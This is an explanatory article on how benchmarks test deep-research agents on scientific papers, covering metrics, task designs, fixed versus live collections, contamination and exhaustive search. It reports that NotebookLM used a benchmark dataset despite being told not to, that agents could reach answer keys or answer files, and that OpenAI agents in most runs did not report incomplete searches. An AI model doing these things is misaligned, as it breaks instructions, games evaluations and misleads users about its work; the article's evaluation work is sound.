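# Evaluating Deep-Research Agents on Scientific Literature: Which Capabilities a Benchmark Should Test

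## What a deep-research agent does and how its work is scored

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches for documents over many steps, reads what it finds and writes an answer with citations. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text and issue commands to other software. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have released such agents for research on the open web, and academic groups have released others that can also search scientific papers. A scientist might use one to find out whether anyone has already tried an idea, or to collect the related work for a new project.

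Deep-research agents tend to write answers that read well whether or not they are right, so people who build or choose these agents test them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions with fixed rules for running an agent on them and scoring its output. Scoring is difficult for scientific literature because a single run may include dozens of searches and page visits, the answer may depend on one cell of one table, and an early mistake can carry through unnoticed to a fluent final paragraph.

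### From a single search to a loop

Retrieval-augmented generation is the older way of connecting a language model to a store of documents. The user's question goes to a search tool once, the tool returns some documents, and the model writes its answer from them. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific literature search, describes this as one operation, D = Retrieve(q), followed by one response.

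A deep-research agent chooses its next action at each step. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, it can think, call a tool with a sub-query qᵢ that it words itself, or answer, and the answer draws on the union of all the document sets D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on that its searches have returned. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open agent of the same name, also lists citing as an action. Thinking here means only that the model writes a note, which is added to the text it will see at its next step. A tool call brings in new information, such as search results or the text of a page. The practice of alternating notes with actions goes back to *ReAct* (2022), and many current agents still follow it.

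Because the agent searches in a loop, its second query can depend on what the first one found. For example, an unfamiliar term in one abstract can become the next search. The agent therefore has to manage its own work. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists four components: planning the queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. Memory has to be managed because a long run accumulates more text than the model can use well, so intermediate findings must be stored, updated and pruned. The agent must also decide when to stop. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes agents that keep issuing near-copies of earlier queries without detecting that the search has stalled.

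### One question through the loop

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the question that started each of 207 computer science projects, and the lead author of each resulting paper checked and revised the description. One of these questions is whether a language model can improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs, without verified answers, rule-based checkers or a separately trained reward model. The rewards usually depend on one of these.

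An agent cannot search effectively with the whole paragraph, so it starts by writing queries. Kim and colleagues print five that a model generated from this question. They cover intrinsic motivation (reward signals that come from the model itself), synthetic reasoning tasks, contrastive learning, self-play, and the way reasoning emerges in models trained only on raw text. The last is partly about how reasoning arises, whereas the project wanted to improve it. A query can also drop a condition, a plainer error that Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call restriction neglect in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. For example, a search for "reinforcement learning for reasoning" would return many papers whose methods need verified answers, which the question rules out.

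A poor query can also make later queries worse. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent was looking for a paper that used physics-informed heuristics. The search tool returned the wrong papers, which had "physics-informed" in their titles. After reading them, the agent relied on the phrase even more in its next queries.

The search then returns a short list of documents. In the experiments that Hu and colleagues ran on their own collection, each search returned five or ten titles with abstracts. The agent doesn't see a paper ranked eleventh unless another query ranks it higher. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed search runs, uses the label "search coverage gap" for cases where the agent never looked at the evidence it needed. Passing over a paper that was on the list is a different fault, though the user sees the same omission in the answer.

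Suppose the agent finds and opens a relevant paper. (The rest of this run is invented.) A table in the paper gives accuracy figures in three columns: the untrained model, the model trained with verified answers, and the model rewarded for agreeing with itself across several attempts. If the PDF-to-text software shifts a column, or the agent mistakes the middle figure for the right-hand one, the agent goes on to use the wrong number. An agent that sees only the extracted text would have difficulty noticing the error. *PaperScope* (Xiong, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on AI papers, therefore includes a tool that returns page images along with the parsed text.

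An agent can draw a bad inference from correct numbers. Suppose one method gained 12 points and another gained 8, but on different test sets and from different starting models. An agent that concludes the first method is better has read both papers accurately but reasoned wrongly. Liang and colleagues describe two related errors. An agent may attach a true fact to the wrong method, person or date, or it may settle early on a candidate that fits the most striking clues and never properly compare it with the others.

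The last step that can fail is writing the answer. Suppose the answer states that rewarding self-agreement improves mathematical reasoning. In many systems, a searcher condenses the pages behind this sentence, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checks each component's output against its input and sorts the faults into four types. The sentence may go beyond anything in the input, which is a hallucination. It may rest on a note that never had a citation. The orchestrator may have dropped the note's citation. Or the sentence may combine two papers and cite only one. In the last three cases the statement may well be true, but the reader cannot check all of it from the sources given.

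### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for such an agent needs questions, a collection of documents, tools for searching and reading them, reference answers, and a metric for scoring the agent's answers against the reference answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, although these are general web pages and not papers. For each question, it provides the correct short answer and identifies the documents that support that answer. Most of the other documents are distractors, which look relevant to some part of a question and may mislead the agent.

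Gold papers are the papers that a benchmark counts as relevant or necessary for a question, but usage varies. Chen and colleagues reserve "gold" for documents that contain the final answer, about 2.9 per question, and call the wider set of supporting documents, about 6.1 per question, evidence documents. Kim and colleagues count a paper as gold if a project's own authors judge that its ideas advanced the project or could have done so. Their distractors include papers that those authors looked at and rejected.

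The tools deserve as much attention as the questions. Every model runs in a harness, the software that gives it tools, limits and instructions, and a small setting in the harness can determine what the agent can do. The search tool in *BrowseComp-Plus* returns five documents per query and only the first 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or a piece of one). For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document contains the answer within those 512 tokens. For the rest, the answer would be missing from the text the agent receives even if it retrieved every gold document.

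The retriever ranks documents for a query, and there are two main families. BM25 matches words, ranking a document higher the more often the query's words occur in it, with more weight for rare words and a correction for document length. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, then returns the documents closest to the query. With the query about intrinsic motivation, BM25 would probably miss a paper that speaks only of "majority votes among the model's own answers", while embedding search might find it. BM25 may well do better when the query is the exact name of a dataset. Either kind of retriever ranks the collection once per query and does not adjust its ranking based on the results. Any adapting is done by the agent, which sees only the top-ranked documents.

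### Turning answers into numbers

Where the task is to find papers, most scoring starts from recall and precision. Recall is the share of the gold papers that the agent found. Precision is the share of the papers it returned that are gold. Suppose a question has 50 gold papers and the agent returns 40 papers, 10 of them gold:

- recall = 10 / 50 = 20%
- precision = 10 / 40 = 25%
- F1 = 2 × 0.20 × 0.25 / (0.20 + 0.25) = 22%

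F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that returned an entire collection of 10,000 papers might have a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.5%. Its F1 would be about 1%, whereas an ordinary average would be just over 50%, which is far too high for an agent that did no filtering.

These formulas don't define "found". *AgentIR* (2026) counts every document the searches returned during the run, whereas Hu and colleagues count the papers in the final text and its citations. If the agent in the example had retrieved 30 of the 50 gold papers and kept 10 in its final text, its recall would be 60% by the first method and 20% by the second. A third variant, Recall@N, counts only the top N places of a ranked list, so with 50 gold papers, Recall@20 cannot exceed 40%. Citation recall instead measures the share of claims in a report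 that their cited sources support.

Other tasks need different measures, such as exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it contains the reference answer (a number or a paper's title, for example). Exact match is inexpensive and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

For open-ended answers, benchmark builders often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Shao and colleagues give each criterion a weight and score the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. An answer that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 gets 4 points out of 6, or 67%.

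An LLM judge is a language model that scores an agent's output. It may check whether a short answer agrees with the reference or apply a rubric. It may also grade a long report side by side with a reference report, as in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

### What a single score leaves out

A benchmark that reports only the share of questions answered correctly doesn't show where an agent fails. An agent that gets each of the five steps above (query, retrieval, reading, inference, writing) right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will complete all five correctly in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs. An agent that performs four steps flawlessly but misreads the decisive table in 41% of runs also scores 59%, though only the second has an obvious fix. Correct answers can mislead too, because the relevant paper may have been in the model's training data, allowing it to answer from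 memory after a useless search.

The score also depends on the search service the agent uses. Chen and colleagues object that many evaluations compare whole systems, each with its own search service, so a higher score may reflect a better retriever rather than a better agent. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) proposes giving each task two weights, one for how hard the evidence is to find and one for how hard it is to reason over, and reporting separate search and reasoning scores. Two scores are more informative than one, but they describe the kind of task on which an agent fails rather than the step at which it failed.

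Somebody has to go through the record of a run to find the step where it went wrong. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to one of four stages: choosing a search direction, using the tools, synthesising the answer, or running into a length limit. Liang and colleagues look for a single critical step, the earliest decision that, if corrected, would have put the right answer back within reach. When bad evidence first appears in a search result, their annotators choose the query if it was at fault, and otherwise the first step that misused the result. The work is slow because the failed runs in their set average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. Liang and colleagues also had to leave out failures whose cause nobody could establish from the record.

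A benchmark can help locate an agent's failures by testing capabilities separately, from finding papers to proposing solutions, and by changing one part of the set-up at a time. Running the same agent with two retrievers shows how much the retriever affects the results. Giving the agent the gold papers at the start, called the gold-paper condition, removes the need to search, so if the answer is still wrong, the fault lies in the reading, the reasoning or the writing.

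## Choosing the capabilities and the tasks that test them

Anyone who wants to test capabilities separately must first decide which ones to test. For scientific literature a reasonable list has five.

Retrieval across many papers means finding most of the relevant work, and a researcher whose agent can't do it may spend months repeating published work. Multi-modal grounding means basing an answer on figures, tables, formulas and pseudocode as well as on running text. Experimental results are mostly in tables and plots, so an agent that reads only prose tends to repeat the abstract's version of them. Multi-source reasoning means drawing a conclusion that needs evidence from several documents, such as whether one method still beats another when both use the same test set. Without it, the researcher gets accurate notes on each paper but has to do the comparison by hand.

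Synthesis means writing an account of how the methods in a body of work developed, how they differ, and how well they perform. If the agent can't do this, the researcher has to read all the papers to get an overview of the field. Solution generation means proposing a method or plan for a research problem from evidence in the literature. An agent without this ability may report past work very well, but it won't help anyone decide what to try next.

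Not every test needs to cover all five capabilities. A lab that only wants help collecting related work can test retrieval alone, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of research ability.

### PaperScope's four categories

Xiong and colleagues designed *PaperScope* to cover nearly this whole list. Its 2,400 questions fall into four categories and 11 sub-tasks. *PaperScope* spreads the evidence for most questions across several AI papers, much of it in figures and tables. Most earlier tests of document reading used one paper at a time, and most tests of agents used general web pages.

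| Category | Sub-tasks | Questions | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic induction | Explicit topic; implicit topic | 400 | Recall@K |
| Reasoning | Comparing figures, tables and charts; reasoning over them; formulas; algorithms; full papers | 1,000 | Exact match |
| Summary | Trends; methods; fine-grained results | 600 | Grades from GPT-5 for fluency, relevance, accuracy, creativity and overall quality, combined with an induction score |
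| Solution | Solution generation | 400 | Two scores from GPT-5, for analysis of the problem's constraints and for use of suitable techniques |

Topic induction is a search task in which the agent looks for papers on a theme. The question can be explicit and name the theme, or implicit and describe a practical problem, such as making reinforcement learning need less data, from which the agent has to work out the theme.

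The reasoning questions are more demanding. To answer one of them, an agent has to find the papers that test methods in MuJoCo (a physics simulator), then compare their training curves to determine on which task, and after how many training steps, any method reaches the highest return. The answer is HalfCheetah at 1.8 × 10⁵ steps. *PaperScope* has no separate category for multi-modal grounding and tests it mainly through reasoning questions like this one, so a low reasoning score may reflect trouble reading figures rather than poor logic.

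Xiong and colleagues based their published scores for 16 systems on a subset of 200 questions, far fewer than the headline total. The subset contains 100 reasoning questions, 60 summaries, 20 topic inductions and 20 solutions.

### Two other ways to divide the work

*PaperScope* groups tasks by the result the researcher wants: a list of papers, an answer, a summary or a plan. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 103 expert-written tasks by the size of what the agent must find.

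- Database navigation (39 tasks) asks for one fact about one entity. In one example, the agent starts from chemical formulas, a plant pathway and a reaction, works out which mouse enzyme catalyses the reaction, and gives the length of its sequence (260).
- Ambiguous literature retrieval (32 tasks) asks for one vaguely described paper. The authors of one such paper made mixed crystals by adjusting the feed ratio. It has six figures, came out after 2018 and has an author called Wang.
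- Missing reference completion (14 tasks) supplies a paragraph without its references, and the agent has to restore them.
- Structured synthesis (18 tasks) asks the agent to fill in a comparison table from many papers.

The metric is accuracy for the first three and recall for the tables. *SciExplore* has no tasks on figures or on proposing solutions. Unlike *PaperScope*, it tests whether agents can use scientific databases and match a claim to its source.

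*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025), which first appeared as Dr.Mi-Bench, divides the agent's workflow into planning, retrieval and reasoning. The benchmark uses 200 original research and review papers from ten fields. For each paper, experts wrote a question from the abstract, a reference plan of five to ten steps, and 15 to 20 statements that the paper shows to be true or false. To score planning, an LLM judge compares the agent's plan with the reference plan step by step. To score retrieval, a program matches the agent's citations against the gold papers by identifier. The reasoning score is the agent's accuracy on the statements, based on its final report.

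The planning score is the hardest of the three to interpret. The reference plan follows the outline of one published paper, and a competent researcher might approach the same question differently. Only one of the five agents tested, Google's Gemini, showed its plan. When Guo and colleagues asked five leading language models for plans, average F1 ranged only from 24% to 28%, which makes it hard to tell good planners from bad ones. They include planning for a fair reason, that a bad plan can cause bad retrieval. But a builder can check that more directly by giving the agent an expert's plan and seeing whether it then finds more of the gold papers.

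### The task list decides who comes first

Tang and colleagues tested three deep-research agents, all from 2025. Tongyi, an open model from Alibaba, is the smallest.

| Agent | Databases | Vague descriptions | Missing references | Table cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | **43.6%** | 50.0% | 34.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 35.9% | **56.3%** | 36.6% | 15.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 23.1% | 43.8% | **59.9%** | **30.1%** |

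A lab would rank Tongyi first and OpenAI last if it tested only databases, and would get the reverse order if it tested only references, without making any scoring mistakes.

Some of these leads are small. Gemini Deep Research succeeded on 18 of the 32 vague descriptions (56.3%), and Gemini 3 Pro with an ordinary search tool succeeded on 17. With 32 questions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or about 9 percentage points, so another set of questions could easily change the order. Tongyi's lead over OpenAI on databases, 17 of 39 against 9, is more reliable because it is about two standard errors of the difference. Tang and colleagues repeated every run four times and found little variation, but repeating the same questions doesn't show how the agents would do on others.

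The same thing happens in other benchmarks. In *PaperScope*, Grok 4 leads on reasoning (36%), DeepSeek-V3.1 on topic induction (26%), Kimi K2 on summaries (57, just ahead of OpenAI's o3 deep research) and o3 deep research on solutions (59). Yet o3 deep research scored zero on topic induction. In *ADRA-Bank*, Grok leads on retrieval but scores only 31% on reasoning, where Gemini and OpenAI get about 60%. Random guessing on true-or-false statements would score about 50%, more than Grok did, so the scoring presumably counts a statement as wrong when the report doesn't cover it.

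The results also cast doubt on ranking tasks by difficulty in advance. Tang and colleagues present their four task types as a progression towards higher-level abilities, yet OpenAI's scores rise over the first three. For the database tasks, they also counted hops, the linked records an agent has to pass through. Human accuracy fell steadily from 67% at two hops to 25% at six, but Tongyi scored 44% at two hops and 63% at five. The exact figures mean little because there were only four to ten tasks at each length, but Tang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the lack of a similar decline. Models often guess the entity from memory and then search for confirmation, so they may skip the hops. A benchmark builder should therefore judge a task's difficulty by testing agents on it rather than by counting its steps.

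### A task label is not proof of the capability

Benchmark builders name a category after the capability they mean to test, but an agent can fail a "reasoning" question for other reasons, most obviously because it never found the relevant papers.

One *PaperScope* question requires an agent to work out how much each paper's method beats its main baseline on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and which method gains most. The correct answer is SDAR, with a gain of 723, but Grok 4 answered NUNO, with 93, a percentage it took from a web search snippet. Xiong and colleagues blame missed gold papers as well as misread tables and charts, so this failure is poor evidence about the agent's reasoning.

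Experts also sorted 40 of Grok 4's failures by cause. In 15 cases the agent had the right document but misread a chart or table. Another 9, fewer than a quarter, were reasoning errors in the narrow sense, where the agent read the values correctly but then reasoned or calculated wrongly. It failed at search in 8, made up an answer despite successful retrieval in 6, and lost key text to a length limit in 2.

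A correct answer can be just as ambiguous. Xiong and colleagues report a run in which Grok 4 correctly named the algorithms underlying two groups of reinforcement learning papers, Soft Actor-Critic and Implicit Q-Learning. Both are standard choices for the settings in the question, so a model might well name them without reading anything. Summaries have a similar problem, because fluent, relevant prose earns some credit even if the agent hasn't found the papers. In *PaperScope*, GPT-5.1 scored 42 on summaries but zero on both reasoning and topic induction.

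Two tasks with the same label can measure different things. *ADRA-Bank* uses "retrieval" for two tasks. For research papers, the agent must find the one paper behind the question, and the commercial agents did so 62% to 76% of the time. For review papers, it must recover the review's whole bibliography, and accuracy was below 4%. Grok's average of 39.8% is therefore far from its accuracy on either task.

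A benchmark can separate capabilities by asking the same question again with one difficulty removed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark of more than 1,900 tasks, does this with every figure and table question. One version gives the model the image itself, another gives it the whole paper as a PDF, and the hardest gives it only the question. On Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, GPT-5.2 has the best figure scores in all three versions: 66.3%, 64.4% and 42.6%. Its score fell by about 2 points when it had to find the figure within the paper, and by another 22 when it also had to find the paper. Much of the shortfall in the hardest version therefore comes from search, which someone who saw only the 42.6% might mistake for poor figure reading. The best table scores are 95%, 88% and 70%, but three different models hold them, so the differences between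 them mix the effect of the task with the effect of the model.

GPT-5.2 got a third of the figure questions wrong even when given the image. The newer models Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra lead the Chartography results listed with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, but they score only about 71%. Although Chartography uses specialised professional charts rather than figures from a set of papers, its results are a good reason to keep multi-modal grounding among the capabilities to test.

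Guo and colleagues apply the same remedy to reasoning. In their end-to-end mode, the agent does everything itself. In their isolated mode, the model receives the expert's plan and the gold papers. OpenAI's o3 deep research correctly judged 61% of the statements about research papers end to end, while the o3 model in isolated mode reached 85%. Better inputs hardly helped on review papers, where the figures were 57% and 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, gaining 7 points on research papers and 29 on reviews. A control result for one model evidently doesn't carry over to another, so a builder has to repeat the control for every system on the list.

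The table below pairs each capability with a task, a metric and at least one such control.

| Capability | Task | Metric | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval across many papers | List the papers in the collection that bear on a described problem | Recall and precision | Same agent with a different retriever; same agent with an expert's plan |
| Multi-modal grounding | Answer a question whose evidence is in one figure or table | Exact match | Supply the paper, then only the image; separately, remove the images and leave the text |
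| Multi-source reasoning | Compare results from several papers and name the largest gain | Exact match | Gold-paper condition; then supply the correct values as well |
| Synthesis | Describe how a group of methods developed | Rubric, plus a check of the citations | Gold-paper condition; same model with no papers at all |
| Solution generation | Propose a method for a problem with stated constraints | Rubric for analysis and for technique | Gold-paper condition; same model with no papers at all |

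Most of these controls give the model something to help explain why it failed, but taking the papers away helps explain why it succeeded, by showing how much of its success comes from memory or good prose. If a model writes an equally good research plan without any papers, its score on that task is not evidence that it can use the literature.

### One broad suite or several narrow tests

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) takes the broad approach. It combines 11 benchmarks, containing more than 2,400 problems in total, that cover literature understanding, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. It also provides standard search tools over the same body of papers, with a cut-off date for most of the literature tests. A user who assembles five tests from five research groups has to set up the common tools, papers and cut-off dates themselves.

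But a suite's size is a poor guide to its coverage. Only five of the 11 benchmarks concern literature, and they contain 617 of the 1,918 test problems, while a single set of data-science coding exercises contains 900.

A benchmark that tests fewer capabilities can measure each one more precisely for the same money. Suppose a lab can afford 200 runs per agent. If it spends them all on one capability, the standard error for a score near 50% is about 3.5 points. If it splits them evenly across five capabilities, each gets 40 runs and the standard error rises to about 8 points, so only large differences between agents will be detectable.

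In *PAPERMIND*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues object to testing abilities in isolation. They argue that reading, interpreting evidence, combining sources and criticising claims interact in understanding a paper, so separate tests make it hard to evaluate the whole process. This is a good objection, because an agent could pass a search test and a reading test and still lose track of what it was looking for once it had forty papers open.

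A benchmark can include both the full task and isolated runs if the isolated runs reuse the full task's questions. *LABBench2* does this with its three versions of each figure question. *AstaBench* does it for a set of biology questions, using two tests described in *Literature Understanding Benchmarks*, a page from Ai2, the institute behind the suite. One test scores the agent's answers to multiple-choice questions. The other uses the same questions but scores only how well the agent ranks papers likely to contain the answer. An agent that ranks the right paper near the top but still answers wrongly probably has a reading problem. For most purposes, the main result should come from the full task, and the isolated runs should be used to explain it.

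### Which sciences the test covers

All the papers in *PaperScope*'s main collections come from AI conferences. Xiong and colleagues also ran a pilot with 24 papers from medicine and mechanics. Their method linked the papers and produced questions about clinical effect sizes and mechanics formulas, with a 95% satisfaction rate among experts. This is decent evidence that the method for making questions works in other fields. But they report no agent scores from the pilot, so *PaperScope* doesn't show how well any agent would do on medical or engineering literature.

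Fields also differ in which abilities matter. Biologists often need details that appear only in a paper's supplementary files, which may be spreadsheets or lists of sequences. According to Edison Scientific, the best score on questions about these files is 36.8%, compared with 85.1% on questions about the papers themselves. In medicine, reviewers have to recognise when a study is unsuitable as evidence. Laurent and colleagues test this by asking why a panel of experts excluded a given study from a systematic review, and the best model scores 90%. *PaperScope* has no category for either ability, and a benchmark builder working in biology or medicine should probably add both to the list of five.

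Covering many fields with little material in each also creates problems. *SciExplore* spans more than ten fields with 103 tasks, which leaves two or three per field for each of its four task types. In *ADRA-Bank*, which has 20 papers per field, OpenAI's agent averaged 66% on reasoning in biology and 45% in finance. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but the scores are too uncertain to rank the fields in between. In *AstaBench*, the long-report test covers only computer science and the multiple-choice test only biology, so the scores can't show whether an agent that does badly on the reports is weak at writing them or at computer science.

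A benchmark builder with 200 questions could choose two contrasting fields and write 20 questions in each field for each of the five capabilities. Spreading the questions over ten fields would leave only four per capability in each field, too few to tell whether an agent struggles with the task or with the field.

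## Choosing the collection of papers: live web or fixed set, and how large

After choosing which capabilities to test, a benchmark builder has to decide where the agent may search. The agent can search either the live web, through its usual search service, or a fixed set of documents that the builder gathers once. A builder who uses a fixed set also has to decide how large it must be, and the results of experiments on size conflict more than one would expect.

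### What a fixed set gains and what it costs

Scientists use these agents on the live web, so a live test comes closest to real work. It includes papers that appeared last week, as well as paywalls, dead links and poor summaries. For many commercial agents it is also the only possible test, because the user can't replace the built-in search tool.

But a live test changes from day to day. If one agent scores 55% in March and another scores 60% in June, the second may be better, or a search engine may have indexed a useful page in April. Some reference answers also go out of date. For example, the answer to a question about the largest reported gain on a dataset changes when someone reports a larger one. Chen and colleagues add that live tests are hard to interpret because commercial search services don't reveal how they rank pages, and expensive to repeat because those services charge for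 use.

With a fixed set, every agent searches the same documents, and a builder can change the retriever while keeping everything else the same. The builder can also check that the set contained the necessary paper before blaming the agent for missing it.

Building such a set takes a lot of work, and some questions have to be dropped. *BrowseComp-Plus* started from *BrowseComp*, a set of 1,266 questions with answers but no supporting pages. Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to find pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 found nothing usable, and another 137 because at least one link could not be downloaded, in some cases because o3 had invented it. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, which left 830 questions. About a third of the questions were lost, and not at random, since a question was more likely to be kept if o3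 could support its answer. The fixed version may therefore slightly favor agents that search the way o3 does.

The distractors in *BrowseComp-Plus* also came from the live web. Chen and colleagues had a model split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent each to a Google search service and kept the pages it returned, up to 100 per query. An agent therefore finds roughly the same wrong pages it would have found on the web.

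Training results for DR Tulu 2, the successor to the open agent that Shao and colleagues built, suggest that searching a fixed set uses much the same abilities as searching the live web. Agents trained on local search matched agents trained on live search. This result is about training, so an agent might still score differently in the two settings.

A fixed set is usually better for comparing agents. Someone who has to test a commercial product on the live web can at least run all the competitors in the same week and save every page the agents open, so others can later check what was available.

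### When the search turns up the answer key

An agent searching the live web can also find the benchmark's own sources. *TaxoBench* takes its reference answers from published survey papers, and agents retrieved the source survey in 119 of 504 runs (24%). An agent that has the survey can copy its list of papers and its categories instead of working them out.

The effect on a score could be large. If the runs that found the survey scored 80% and the others 40%, the average would be 49%, nine points above what the agent achieves unaided. The best way to measure the leak is to run the same questions again with the survey blocked. Comparing the two groups of runs could mislead, because a survey is probably easier to find when its field is well known, and questions in such fields may be easier anyway.

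*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) reports that for about 3% of the questions in three popular question sets, search agents found copies of the dataset, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

Telling an agent not to use a benchmark's public dataset is a weak safeguard. In one evaluation, Google's NotebookLM used the dataset despite being told not to. Benchmark builders who test on the live web should block the source papers and the dataset's pages in the search tool, then check the logs for copies at other addresses.

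A fixed set makes it easier to keep the source survey from the agent, since the builder can leave it out. The agent must also have no other way to reach it. An agent that can run programs may be able to read other files on the same computer, including the answer file.

### Why size matters

Suppose a collection contains 20 relevant papers. An agent that judges every document recognises 90% of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. This is a good reader by most standards, and its recall is 90% however large the collection is. Its precision depends almost entirely on the size:

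| Documents | Relevant papers accepted | Other papers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 1,500 | 18 | 14.8 | 55% |
| 50,000 | 18 | 499.8 | 3.5% |

To keep 91% precision among 50,000 documents, the agent could wrongly accept only about one irrelevant paper in 28,000. A test on 200 documents can't show whether it is that accurate, because even an agent that wrongly accepts one irrelevant paper in 1,000 would usually make no mistakes.

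Real agents judge only the documents their searches return, so the table is closer to a worst case than a forecast. It still shows why a high score on a small collection is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a large one.

The size of the collection affects how to interpret the scores on *PaperScope*. Xiong and colleagues give the size as 202 to 1,500 documents, but list it as 500 or more when they compare the benchmark with others. The published scores appear to come from the smallest collection, of 202 papers, although the account of the experiments doesn't give the size. At 250 words each, 202 abstracts would total about 50,000 words, which a current model can read all at once. If the agents did search only 202 papers, their scores are weak evidence of how they would search 1,500, and the size of the collection wouldn't explain the low scores on topic induction, where the best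 agent reached 26%.

### Finding every relevant document

Some searches are useful only if they are complete. A doctor who wants all the published cases of a drug reaction can't stop at the first ten. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested how well agents do complete searches, using models that were weeks old when the results came out in November 2026.

Zhang and colleagues converted existing labelled datasets into ten search tasks in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The collections range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents, and the agent should return roughly 4% to 8% of the documents in each. Because every document has a label, they could calculate recall exactly, which nobody can do on the live web.

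Two of the ten collections consist of scientific papers. BioDEX has 7,108 biomedical papers, and the agent must find every one that reports a particular drug reaction, such as acute kidney injury. Evidence Inference 2.0 has 8,162 documents made from 2,898 articles on clinical trials. Each document pairs a full article with one comparison, such as aspirin versus placebo for headache duration, and the agent must find every comparison in which the treatment significantly lowered the outcome. The third medical collection, MedQA+, contains patient notes based mostly on exam questions.

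GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. All three could write and run programs but had no access to the internet or to other projects on the disk. Zhang and colleagues drew ten random halves of each collection, which gave 100 runs per agent.

Opus 5.5 had the best average F1, at 64.4%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents only 100 documents per task, average F1 was between 92.9% and 94.0%. They conclude that the agents judge single documents well but struggle to find all the relevant ones.

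Part of that 30-point gap may arise because half the documents in the small samples were targets, compared with about 5% in the full collections. A reader with 93.5% precision and 93.5% recall on a balanced sample wrongly accepts 6.5% of the irrelevant documents. At the same error rates, in a collection with 5% targets, its precision would be 43% and its F1 only 59%, even if it read every word. A reader whose mistakes were nearly all misses would lose much less. For example, if it had 99% precision and 88% recall on the balanced sample, its F1 would fall from 93% to 86%.

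Recall is better evidence, because the proportion of targets doesn't enter into the calculation. Zhang and colleagues measured it at several sizes:

| Agent | 10% of the collection | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 80.0% | 62.8% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 84.3% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.2% | 81.9% | 81.2% |

The middle column comes from the 100 main runs, and the other columns come from three runs per task. Both OpenAI models lost more than 30 points, while Opus 5.5 lost 3. Precision hardly changed for any of them. This stable precision is consistent with the worked example, because the number of targets grows with the collection in *MExAS* but stays at 20 in the example.

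The difference in recall comes from how the agents search. The OpenAI models read a small sample, write rules that seem to pick out the targets, and run the rules over everything else. In the largest task, which asks for every statement that its accompanying passage contradicts, GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 documents and wrote rules about negations, numbers, actions and dates. About 99% of the collection never appeared in its context. It returned 3,260 documents, including 2,057 of the 11,638 targets, for a recall of 18%. Opus 5.5 divided the same collection into 179 parts and had copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, read them. Its recall was 80%.

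Reading every document is expensive. The table gives the cost of all ten tasks at half size. The last row is for a simple program by Zhang and colleagues that feeds every document to a cheap model, GPT-6-Luna, in batches of up to 20.

| Agent | Tokens used, as a multiple of the collection | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.06 | $36 | 64.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.08 | $173 | 65.0% | 69.6% |
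| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.56 | $317 | 60.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 1.61 | $29 | 43.5% | 80.8% |

The cheap program, a plain loop over the files, found almost as many targets as Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the money, though more than half of what it returned was wrong. Tests of exhaustive search should include a baseline like this, because without one, readers could mistake Opus 5.5's 82% recall for evidence of skilful searching.

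Most users would probably accept an incomplete search if the agent told them about it. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents did not report in their final message that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 reported that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned a narrower limitation. A benchmark can easily score this by checking whether the final message agrees with the log.

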